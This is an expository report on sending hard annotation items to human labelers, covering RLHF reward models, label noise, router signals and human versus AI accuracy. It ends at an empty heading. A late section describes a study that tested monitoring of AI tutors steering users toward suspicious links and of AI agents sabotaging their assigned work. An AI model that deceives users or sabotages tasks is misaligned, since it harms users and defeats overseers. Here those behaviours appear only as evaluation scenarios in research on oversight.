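# Sending Only the Hardest Items to Human Annotators: Label Noise and Its Effect on Reward Learning

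## Background: preference labels, reward models and routing

In selective human annotation, an AI system labels most of a dataset, and paid annotators label only the items on which the AI is uncertain. An item might be a pair of answers to compare or a sentence to fact-check. Developers of language models use this method to save money when they build training data and when they check a finished model's output. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a paper on annotating historical documents, calls it the dominant way of combining human and AI labels.

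Sending only the hardest items to human annotators saves money, but it relies on people correctly labeling what the AI cannot. These items may well confuse people too, in which case the human labels for them contain more mistakes than human labels in general. How much this matters depends on what a model learns from the labels, so this section describes the training method first.

### Preference pairs

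The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) traces to economics, philosophy and optimal control in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label that marks the better answer. In *Lecture 2* of a course on the same subject, Lambert gives an example that few annotators would hesitate over. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer is that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the other is that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff".

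Developers prefer to collect comparisons between answers from the model they are training, or a closely related one, so many real pairs contain similar answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, noted that such pairs often have no clear right choice, and that labellers disagreed even when they understood the task the same way.

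Annotators can usually indicate how strongly they prefer one response to another. Lambert reports that a common format is a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle; an eight-point scale removes the tie. Developers usually reduce the rating to a binary label before training, so a slight preference for A counts as much as a strong one. Meta made an exception for Llama 2 by adding a term for preference strength to the training formula, but dropped the term in Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk.

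Label noise means labels that differ from the correct label, but for preferences it is not always clear which label is correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Only the second case is plainly an error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for keeping each annotator's label, because disagreement can reflect real differences in what people value. To measure accuracy, researchers compare each label with a reference label, which they treat as correct even though it may be wrong.

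Label noise can be uniform, meaning every item has the same chance of a wrong label, or difficulty-dependent, meaning harder items have a higher chance. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people compared short video clips of an agent's behaviour, allowed for some uniform noise by assuming a 10% chance that the person answered at random. A random choice between two clips is wrong half the time, so this assumption implies an error rate of at least 5%, however obvious the comparison.

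### From pairs to a reward model

A reward model turns these verdicts into scores. It is typically a language model with an added final layer that outputs a single number for each answer. The standard way to connect the scores with the labels is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the margin is r(A) − r(B). A margin of zero gives a probability of one half, and a large positive margin gives a probability near one. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score has no meaning on its own.

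Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels it sees as probable as possible. For each pair it minimises the log-loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The formula then puts the probability that an annotator prefers A at sigmoid(1), or about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. In the second case, training reduces the loss by lowering A's score and raising B's. If A is the better answer, that label is noise, and it pushes the scores in the wrong direction.

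The Bradley-Terry formula also assumes that annotators make more errors on harder items, and that items are hard only because the two answers have similar true scores. If A scores 1.1 and B scores 1.0, the probability of preferring A is only 0.52, so annotators who followed the formula would pick the worse answer 48% of the time. Real annotators also make errors for other reasons, such as missing knowledge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats the model as a local approximation that is popular because its loss is simple.

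This loss is still used in industry. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models, used it to train a reward model on human preference pairs, starting from a 72-billion-parameter language model, and found that a single pass through the data worked best.

Developers then use the scores to train another model. Usually, a language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on. In rejection sampling, a simpler method, developers generate several answers per prompt and keep the best-scoring ones as training examples. With both methods, the reward model scores far more answers than people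 labelled, and a false pattern it learned from wrong labels can affect any of those scores.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that needs no separate reward model. DPO applies the same log-loss to the language model, replacing the score for each answer with the model's probability of that answer relative to the starting model's. A mislabelled pair therefore affects the language model directly.

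### Why AI labels most items, and why people still label some

Price explains most of the shift to AI labels. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs at least a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while an AI label costs less than a cent. Human labelling is also slow to organise. A small contract with a data vendor, at around $500,000, might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, and buyers expect to discard much of the early batches.

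AI labels have their own faults. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) lists several documented ones, including a preference for longer answers, sensitivity to the order of the answers, and favouritism towards answers from the judge's own model family. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" while AI data is the reverse. This matters for routing because random mistakes tend to average out over many labels, whereas more labels from the same AI reinforce its consistent biases.

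There is also a principled reason to ask people, since the training is meant to capture human preferences. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) makes this explicit by defining bias as any difference between the AI's preference probabilities and the human ones. Under that definition, an AI that avoids a mistake most people make counts as biased.

Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, though companies still regard human data as a competitive advantage. In published research, he sees a tendency to send most data to an AI and a set of challenging items to people.

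### The router

The router is the rule that decides who labels an item. In its basic form it works in three steps:

1. The AI labels every item and attaches a confidence to each label.
2. The router compares that confidence with a fixed threshold.
3. Above the threshold the AI's label stands. At or below it the item goes to people, and their label replaces the AI's.

Routed items are the ones sent to people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) ran their AI 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. They measured confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. At a confidence threshold of 0.62, people labelled 280 of the 1,918 sentences, about 15%. This kind of router can't catch confident mistakes, because an item that the AI gets wrong in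 all 50 runs never reaches a person.

Other designs use different signals for routing. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) first trains a reward model on the AI's own labels, then looks for pairs where the model's scores barely support the label or contradict it. People correct some of these labels, and the cycle repeats with a new reward model. *AURA* (2026) instead estimates, for each pair, the probability that a human would agree with the AI's verdict, and uses the estimate to refine the labels under a limited budget for human review.

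Designs like these often take the human label as the truth. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually clear example. Its router uses two thresholds to send easy items to a fast model, harder ones to a slower reasoning model and the hardest to people. The paper proves that, with high probability, the overall error rate stays below a limit that the user sets. But the proof scores every final label against the human one, so any item sent to people counts as correct by definition. If the router sent 15% of items to people and they mislabelled a quarter of those, the guarantee would not cover the errors in 3.75% of the dataset, a large omission for a user who had set a 5% limit.

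### The argument in five premises

The case against sending only the hardest items to people runs as follows:

1. The router picks items on which the AI is uncertain, and the AI makes more errors there than elsewhere.
2. People also make more errors on those items.
3. The human labels acquired through the router therefore contain a larger share of errors than human labels on randomly chosen items would.
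4. Those errors harm the reward model enough to cancel much of the benefit of asking people.
5. Redundancy, meaning more than one label per item, or better aggregation, meaning a better rule for combining the labels, can repair the damage.

Premise 1 describes what a router is for, and it holds whenever the AI's confidence is a fair guide to its accuracy. Premise 2 is an empirical claim and may not hold for every task. For example, an AI may be unsure about a joke that any native speaker would understand. Premise 3 is about exposure, the share of acquired labels that are wrong, and it follows from premise 2 by arithmetic.

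Most of the dispute is over premise 4. High exposure is not enough to establish it, because labels with many errors can still be better than the AI labels they replace. The premise also depends on error location, meaning which items get the wrong labels, since a wrong label on a close pair might harm a reward model less than one on an obvious pair. Someone could therefore accept the first three premises and still think routing is worthwhile. Premise 5 depends on how annotators err. Extra labels help if people make mistakes independently, but help much less if they all believe the same plausible falsehood.

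### Three comparisons

Whether routing is worthwhile depends on which of three alternatives it is compared with. Comparing it with all-AI labels shows how much the human labels add. Comparing it with sending the same number of randomly chosen items to people shows how much the selection adds. Comparing it with all-human labels shows how much quality is lost, if any, by using fewer human labels. Jain and colleagues compare their routed labels with AI ratings alone and with human ratings alone. Xu and colleagues emphasize the comparison with full human annotation, and report matching it with 6–7% of the human effort.

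A hypothetical example shows how far the answers can diverge. Of 1,000 items, 200 are hard, and the budget covers 200 human labels. The AI errs on 5% of easy items and 40% of hard ones, while people err on 10% and 30%, respectively. The router identifies the hard items perfectly.

| Who labels | Wrong labels among all 1,000 | Wrong labels among those from people |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels everything | 120 | none acquired |
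| People label the 200 hard items | 100 | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| People label 200 random items | 124 | 28 of 200 (14%) |
| People label everything | 140 | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

Routing more than doubles the exposure here, as premise 3 predicts, but its dataset still has the fewest wrong labels of the four. This result is sensitive to human error on the hard items. If people got 45% of them wrong, routing would leave 130 wrong labels, more than using the AI alone but fewer than the 170 from people labelling everything.

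The totals also assume that the developer trains on all 1,000 labels. In the original example, a developer who discards the AI's labels and trains a reward model only on the 200 human labels must choose between a dataset with 30% errors and one with 14%.

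## What makes an item hard, and how human accuracy falls with difficulty

In the hypothetical dataset above, routing hard items to people left fewer wrong labels than using the AI alone when people erred on 30% of those items, but more when they erred on 45%. The realistic error rate depends on why the items are hard. Some items are hard for an AI but take a person two minutes with a search engine. Others are hard for both, and some have no correct label.

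### Four kinds of hardness

An item may be hard for any of these reasons:

1. The AI lacks the knowledge to label it.
2. Labelling it takes skill or time that the annotators lack.
3. The two answers are nearly equal in quality.
4. People disagree because their values differ, so no single label is correct.

Four preference pairs show why the reasons need separating.

The first pair consists of two long proofs of the same theorem. One is valid, and the other, forty lines in, divides by a quantity that could be zero, so an annotator can label the pair wrongly. Finding the error takes mathematical training and perhaps an hour of reading, and an annotator paid by the item has little reason to spend that long. Someone who skims will find both proofs convincing and choose on other grounds, such as layout.

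Next, suppose two answers give different opening years for a small railway station. The AI may never have seen the date in its training data, but an annotator can look it up. Annotators can still choose the wrong label, mostly by skipping the search, so their instructions matter. For the dataset of about 40,000 preference pairs in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) encouraged annotators to search the internet and forbade them to use language models. Routing should work best on this kind of item, because the annotator can find the fact that the AI lacks.

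When two poems are equally good, neither preference label is wrong, but a reward model can't learn anything about quality from either one. Many annotation forms still require a choice. The scale in HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, has three strengths of preference in each direction and no tie. If a researcher then scores the choices against a reference label, about half will be wrongly counted as errors.

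Finally, suppose a user asks for help writing a letter to a terminally ill parent in favour of assisted dying. One answer drafts the letter and the other declines. Thoughtful people will choose differently, and a label is wrong only if it misreports the annotator's own view, for example because of a misreading. A developer can create a correct label by writing a rule for such requests, but the label then records whether the annotator followed the rule, not necessarily which answer they prefer.

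Real tasks mix these difficulties. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) describes one in which annotators grade local electricity grids by how much solar and other local generation the grids can absorb. The annotators differ in background knowledge, may disagree, and may refuse to grade a grid that looks too complicated. The survey contrasts this with the traditional assumption in active learning (the study of which items to label) that a single annotator is always available and always right.

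### What the router can detect

A router works from the AI's outputs, so it has no direct measure of the annotators' skill or time. It can only detect that kind of hardness when the AI happens to struggle on the same items. Routers commonly use four signals:

- **Vote share:** the share of repeated runs in which the AI gives its most common verdict.
- **Stated confidence:** the AI's own report of how sure it is.
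- **Predictive entropy:** −Σ p log p, summed over the possible verdicts, where p is the probability the AI gives each one. It is zero when the AI is certain and highest when all verdicts are equally likely.
- **Predicted margin:** the difference between a reward model's scores for the two answers.

For a preference pair with two possible verdicts, the reward model's margin, the probability it gives the better-scoring answer, and the entropy all put items in the same order, because a smaller margin always means a probability closer to one half and a higher entropy. A margin of 1, for example, corresponds to a probability of 0.73 and an entropy of 0.84 bits. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) cites the probability of the AI's chosen verdict as a popular confidence measure. Its method calibrates the confidence threshold so that the verdicts the AI keeps match the majority of human annotators at a guaranteed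 rate.

An experiment on open questions in *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly what the signals pick up. The researchers prepared 539 questions in three versions each. One version has a single right answer, another accepts any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the last omits so much context that nobody could answer it without asking for clarification. Five language models answered the questions, and the researchers tested how well 16 measures of uncertainty separated good answers from bad ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 no better than chance.

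| Signal | Single right answer | Several right answers | Single-answer and ambiguous questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among repeated samples | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Entropy over distinct meanings | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

All four signals work best when missing knowledge is the only problem. When a question has several right answers, the AI looks more uncertain than it is. If it knows N equally good answers and gives each a probability of 1/N, its measured uncertainty about any one of them is log N, even though every answer is right. Ambiguous questions have the opposite effect. The models almost never asked for clarification, and instead picked one reading and answered it with apparent confidence. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) found that uncertainty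 measures fell to close to random performance on ambiguous questions.

If the same pattern holds for preference pairs, a router will send people too many pairs of equally good answers. It may also leave some contested requests to the AI, because the AI consistently applies one side's interpretation.

Missing knowledge can also go undetected. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all of a model's answers to a question had the same meaning, they were wrong nearly half the time. Vote share misses these errors. Stated confidence might catch some of them, but its quality varies greatly between models. On single-answer questions, GPT-4.1 scored 0.86 and Llama-3.1-8B only 0.43. None of the five models Goloburda and colleagues tested was a reasoning model, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the table may understate how well stated confidence now works.

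A small predicted margin can mean that the two answers are close in quality, that the reward model has learned too little to tell them apart, or that its training labels came from people who split evenly over a question of values.

An AI can also be unsure when people are confident. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), people and an AI judge each decided which of two stories was more like a reference story and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. When the AI rated its confidence 2 or 3, it agreed with people no more often than chance, even when the people were confident. When the AI's rating was 5 and the people's was 4 or 5, they agreed at least 94% of the time.

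### The accuracy curve

When one answer really is better, the standard choice model, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with one addition, gives the probability that a person picks it:

P(person picks the better answer) = sigmoid(b × |margin|)

Here the margin is the true one, and the added factor b measures how sharply the person perceives it. With b = 1, the formula gives:

| True margin | Probability of picking the better answer | Wrong labels per 100 |
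|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | none, as neither answer is better |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 38 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 12 |

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, explain where b comes from. Suppose a person perceives each answer's quality as its true score plus a random error, and picks whichever answer seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the probability takes exactly the sigmoid form, and b is one divided by the scale of the errors. Khorasani and colleagues let that scale vary from prompt to prompt, since a vague prompt may produce noisier choices than a clear one. Doubling the scale halves b, which cuts accuracy on a pair with a margin of 2 from 88% to 73%.

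The margin and the noise can't be separated using choices alone, because doubling both leaves every probability unchanged. Annotators might pick the better of two nearly equal poems 55% of the time because the margin is tiny, and the valid proof 55% of the time because the margin is large but they can barely see it. A mathematician, whose b is higher, would do much better on the proofs, but hiring a poet would help far less because the two poems hardly differ in quality. A developer who sees only the 55% can't tell which situation applies.

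### Measured curves

To measure directly how accuracy falls with difficulty, researchers would need to know the true margin between the answers in each pair. As a substitute, they can use how strongly annotators in preference datasets said they preferred one answer. Studies usually find that agreement rises with stated strength, but the size of the effect depends heavily on whose judgments are compared and which pairs the researchers kept.

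*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how consistently people repeat their own judgments. Participants judged pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, where one answer drew on stored personal details and the other did not. Ten of them returned three days later and judged a total of 75 comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. Where they had first called an answer much better, they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%). Where they had called it slightly better, they did so in 17 of 29 (59%). With so few comparisons, the 15-point gap could be chance, but even strong preferences reversed or became ties in about a quarter of cases.

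*Llama 2* (2023) gives an older breakdown of how often a reward model agreed with human annotators. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the reward model picked the annotator's choice in 80.7% of pairs that the annotator had marked "significantly better". The figure fell to 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for "negligibly better" or unsure. These figures combine the reward model's errors with the annotators'. Meta reports that annotators also agreed with each other more when the two responses were more distinct. In a separate evaluation of finished models, three raters judged each comparison, and their inter-rater reliability ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect. It was lowest when the two models had similar win rates.

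The results for HelpSteer3-Preference seem very different. Khorasani and colleagues hid one annotator's judgement at a time and, where the remaining annotators all favoured the same answer, checked whether the hidden judgement favoured it too. It did in 96.35% of cases where the others' preference was weak, and in 100% where it was moderate or strong.

Those perfect scores probably result from how Wang and colleagues cleaned the data. They collected three to five judgements per pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero, kept the three closest together, and dropped the pair if those differed by more than two points. If two annotators gave +2, the mildest possible dissent was −1, which is three points away, so the pair would be dropped. If the limit applies to the gap between the highest and lowest judgement, a pair with a dissenter could survive only if the other two annotators both gave +1.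 Khorasani and colleagues could therefore have found only 100% agreement in the moderate and strong groups.

The filter also raises the dataset's published agreement score, a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Wang and colleagues credit the score partly to removing outlying judgements and high-disagreement pairs. This may be a sensible way to prepare data for training, but a developer can't use the score to predict how well people will do on hard items, because the filter has removed many of them.

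Agreement is much lower when researchers count every pair. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Kappa was about 0.5 for law and for science and technology, but only 0.35 for the arts and 0.37 for daily life. This fits the distinction between checkable items and items that depend on taste or values, though it is weak evidence about difficulty within a topic.

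*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) collected labels from five people for each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. An AI judge matched the most common human label much more often on turns where people agreed more, so the turns that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the AI judge.

### Agreement is not accuracy

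Almost all of these figures measure agreement. The link to accuracy is simple only under strong assumptions. If two annotators each pick the better answer with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability:

p² + (1 − p)²

If two annotators independently label a binary item and each is right with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². They agree 82% of the time at p = 0.9 and 58% of the time at p = 0.7. They also agree 58% of the time at p = 0.3, so we can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether annotators are usually right or usually wrong. If their errors aren't independent, this relation between agreement and accuracy no longer holds, and annotators who share a false belief can agree every time and always be wrong.

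Disagreement between annotators is poor evidence of error. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of AI responses were. Their ratings correlated at 0.69 for form but only 0.45 for meaning. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the same annotators gave stable ratings when they saw pairs again in reversed order, and gave the top score in 46 of 48 checks with identical responses. They probably disagreed about what counts as having the same meaning.

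A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, because it doesn't add a second person's noise. The research-report study confuses agreement with accuracy when it treats its 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. Suppose each expert independently picks the generally favoured report just under 83% of the time. Two experts will then agree on about 71% of pairs, while a model that always picks the favoured report will match a single expert almost 83% of the time.

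Developers also use agreement to decide who may annotate. For *HPSv3* (2025), a model of human preferences between images, 20 professional artists labelled 600 image pairs and reached 80% convergence. Annotators had to match the artists' labels on at least 16 of 20 of these pairs to join the project. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each new pair, and the developers trained only on pairs for which confidence in the annotators' shared choice exceeded 95%. This is a reasonable way to learn a widely shared taste, but people with stable, unusual tastes fail the test, as do people who click at random. If the artists share a bias, the test also favours people who have it.

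### Guessing and being misled

The accuracy curve never falls below 50%, because the worst case it allows is a person who can't tell the answers apart. Real accuracy can go lower when something makes the worse answer attractive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes among the common sources of preference error the tendency of longer answers to look more helpful. An extra term can represent such an attraction:

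P(person picks the better answer) = sigmoid(b × (margin − appeal))

Here the margin is positive and the appeal is the worse answer's unearned advantage. Suppose the valid proof is better by a margin of 1, but the flawed proof's neat layout gives it an appeal of 1.85. With b = 1, only 30% of annotators pick the valid proof. If they compare the same surface features more carefully, so that b rises to 2, they become more consistent with themselves and with each other, but only 15% pick the valid proof.

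Misled annotators can teach a reward model the wrong preference, whereas annotators who guess teach it none. If the model trains on many labels for one pair, the log-loss pushes the better answer's score minus the other's towards log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of labels that favour the better answer. Pure guessing gives p = 0.5 and a difference of zero, so the developer has wasted the money spent on labels. With p = 0.3 the difference is −0.85, so the model learns to prefer the flawed proof. Collecting more labels brings the average of the guessed labels closer to zero, but it doesn't correct the misled group's error and makes that error look better established.

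In a dataset with one label per item, a 50% error rate might mean that everyone guessed, or that people were reliably right on half the items and reliably wrong on the rest. Agreement between annotators would distinguish the two cases, but finding which unanimous labels were wrong would still require reference labels from a more dependable source.

### Do the labels express preferences at all?

The argument so far has assumed that annotators have preferences and that their labels report them with some error. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. It draws on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. According to the paper, a label may reflect a real preference, a view the annotator formed on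 the spot from whatever stood out, or a faulty question, or it may come from someone who has no opinion and answers to be cooperative.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistently people scored similar items in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, which both use a scale from 0 to 100. They counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if the same person had scored two very similar items 15 or more points apart. This was true of 20% of such pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

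The paper then classifies 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt and reply were identical. It attributes 25 to the absence of any real opinion and 14 to views constructed on the spot. The sample includes only cases in which the scores differed, so these counts don't show what fraction of all labels lack a real opinion behind them.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards leniency and won't average out. However, the scale may explain part of the pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything above 90 has little room for a 15-point difference and will look consistent for that reason alone.

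The best reply to the paper is that people are unstable, but that this may harm a reward model less than the paper implies, partly because reward models usually learn from comparisons, whereas both datasets in the paper's analysis contain ratings. A person whose use of a 100-point scale drifts from day to day may still prefer the same answer. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected expert judgements of aesthetic quality in both formats, partly supports this. Annotators' rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave ratings. Their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, so they were using the numbers differently. Comparisons are still unstable, though. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten people who returned after three days repeated only 68% of their pairwise choices.

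The other part of the reply is that the standard choice model already allows for instability. A person who would choose A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, equivalent to a margin of 1.1 when b = 1. Random choices from a person with no opinion are equivalent to a margin of zero, which is what the reward model should learn from them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept the 75% case but object that the choice model can't distinguish a missing preference from a balanced one, or handle choices that vary with wording or with the order of the answers.

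The missing preferences seem less serious for reward learning, since random choices add noise to the data without biasing the scores. Choices that follow the wording are more serious, because a reward model can learn to reward the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably measure stable preferences, and that nobody has yet shown whether filtering out inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

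Their concession about clear differences does little to reassure a developer who routes by predicted margin. Such a router sends people the pairs for which the AI predicts no clear difference. These include close answers and contested requests, where preferences are likely to be least stable.

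## Human and AI accuracy on the items that get routed

People may be least reliable on the items that a router sends them, but routing still improves the labels if the AI would have done worse. To find out which is more accurate, researchers need to test both on the same uncertain items. Most of the measurements below come from fact-checking and exam-style questions, which have reference answers. Preference pairs usually have no reference answers, so these results apply to preference labelling only by analogy.

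### Counting errors in a mixed dataset

Suppose a router sends a share f of the items to people, and the developer keeps all the labels. The share of wrong labels is then:

dataset error = (1 − f) × AI error on kept items + f × human error on routed items

Kept items are those for which the AI's label stands. If the AI had labelled everything, its errors on the kept items would be the same, so the gain from routing depends only on the routed items:

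gain over AI alone = f × (human accuracy on routed items − AI accuracy on routed items)

Compared with sending the same number of randomly chosen items to people, the gain is:

gain over random selection = f × (fall in AI accuracy − fall in human accuracy)

Routing beats random selection whenever the AI's accuracy drops more than people's between the full set of items and the routed ones. It beats using the AI alone only if the AI's drop exceeds people's by more than the AI's lead in accuracy on the full set.

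### Fact-checking a chatbot's sentences

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues provides every number used in these formulas. Its 1,918 sentences came from replies that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The AI fact-checker, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, searched the web and labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate.

On average, about 33 of the AI's 50 runs per sentence passed the format check. With only two possible verdicts, the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority could not fall below 0.5. At the threshold of 0.62, a sentence with 33 valid runs went to people if 20 runs agreed and stayed with the AI if 21 did.

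The researchers recruited 475 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, to rate all the sentences without AI help. The analysis used an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. The majority verdict was right for 80.6% of sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI. But on the 280 sentences below the threshold, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Combining the human labels for those 280 sentences with the AI's confident labels gave an accuracy of 89.3%.

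The same results as approximate counts, with the random selection calculated from the overall averages, are:

| Who labels | Wrong labels among all 1,918 | Wrong labels among those from people |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels everything | 236 | none acquired |
| People label the 280 least confident sentences | 206 | 80 of 280 (29%) |
| People label 280 random sentences | 256 | 54 of 280 (19%) |
| People label everything | 372 | 372 of 1,918 (19%) |

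The first three premises all hold here. The AI's error rate was about 8% on the sentences it kept and 40% on those it routed to people. People's error rate also rose, from about 18% to 29%. The human labels acquired through routing therefore contained about 50% more errors than labels on random sentences would have, although the dataset as a whole became more accurate.

The extra noise on these harder sentences still removed nearly half of the expected gain. If people had been as accurate on the routed sentences as they were overall (80.6%), the gain over the AI alone would have been 2.9 percentage points, but it was only 1.6. Sending 280 random sentences to people would have made the dataset about one point worse.

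These last comparisons depend on the accuracy of the human majority vote, which the paper reports inconsistently. An appendix gives it as 84.7% for the same experiment, without explaining the difference. With that figure, the predicted gain would be 3.5 points and the loss from random selection 0.4. The measured gain would still be 1.6 points, because it depends only on the routed sentences.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to report the result, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. The exaggeration is probably modest, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. The 0.62 threshold later gave 90.3% with labels from more practised people, but this was still on the same sentences.

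Errors in the reference labels are a more difficult problem. Each label was the majority verdict of three trained human fact-checkers, and the researchers found the labels very accurate when they reviewed some of them. But any mistakes are likely to be concentrated in the hard sentences. If 10% of the reference labels on the routed sentences were wrong, independently of the AI's and the participants' mistakes, correcting for this would raise people's accuracy to about 77% and the AI's to 63%. People's true lead would then be larger than the measured one. But if the same web page misled both the fact-checkers and the participants, the study would count the participants' wrong answers as right and could count a correct AI answer as wrong.

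### A harder mix of tasks

Jain also directed a follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind RLTHF), which tested whether the result extends beyond fact-checking. The team assembled 1,886 items from nine sources. The tasks included answering questions about long stories and graduate-level science, solving logic puzzles, and judging whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The team dropped one source from the routing experiments because the AI already answered 98.3% of its questions correctly.

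The AI, GPT-5-mini, answered each item 20 times, with a stated confidence each time. The researchers averaged the stated confidence over the runs that gave the most common answer. They used 40% of the items to work out how to convert this average into an estimated probability of being right and to set the routing thresholds, then tested the result on the remaining 952 items. This split avoids the main statistical weakness of the earlier study.

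Across the test items, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best combination of the two reached 69.3%, a gain of four items out of 952 over the AI alone, but it also used people's stated confidence, which a developer can't know before paying for their labels. A threshold on only the AI's confidence gave 69.2%, and all the gain came from three items in FACTS Search, a set of questions that people can research online.

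Xu and colleagues also examined the items on which the AI was least confident, taking the bottom 10% from most sources and the bottom 20% from one. On the 122 of these in the test set, individual people were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%. A majority vote raised the human figure to 35.2%, three items fewer than the AI. If people had labelled all 122, the dataset's accuracy would have fallen by about 0.3 percentage points with majority votes, or 1.2 with one label per item.

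People's accuracy clearly fell on these items. Part of the fall came from the mix of sources, since the low-confidence set contained a larger share of puzzles that people found hard in general. If people had matched their usual accuracy within each source, their majority vote would have been right on about 45% of the set. The remaining fall of about 10 points is close to the 9-point fall in the fact-checking study, but this may be a coincidence because several sources contributed fewer than a dozen items.

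FACTS Search gives slight support to routing. On its 20 test items with the lowest confidence, the human majority was right on nine and the AI on six. People also got 12 FACTS Search questions right that the AI got wrong. Each needed only a single fact that could be found by a direct search, such as the oldest film produced by Catherine Deneuve. These questions resemble the one about the railway station's opening year.

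The deception tasks gave the opposite result. In one, participants read conversations in which an AI tutor might be steering a user towards a suspicious link. Another used records of AI agents that might be sabotaging their assigned work. None of the 39 confidence measures the researchers tried separated the AI's correct verdicts from its wrong ones better than chance. On the 17 deception items in the test set where the AI was least confident, it was right on 14 and the human majority on nine. Premise 1, that the AI makes more errors on the items it is unsure about, therefore did not hold on these tasks.

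People and the AI often caught different kinds of deception. People noticed attempts to extract an email address, for example, while the AI noticed suspicious links disguised as educational resources. On the sabotage records, they disagreed about 60% of the time, compared with the roughly 51% expected if their errors were unrelated. A router could have used these differences if it had a signal other than confidence.

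The study is weak evidence against routing in general. It used one AI model and recruited members of the public through Prolific, some of whom had to answer questions written for specialists. The researchers estimated that a study of this size had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points, so the data can't distinguish a small benefit from none. They also took questions from public benchmarks, which GPT-5-mini may have seen in training.

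### Delegating uncertain statements at MIT

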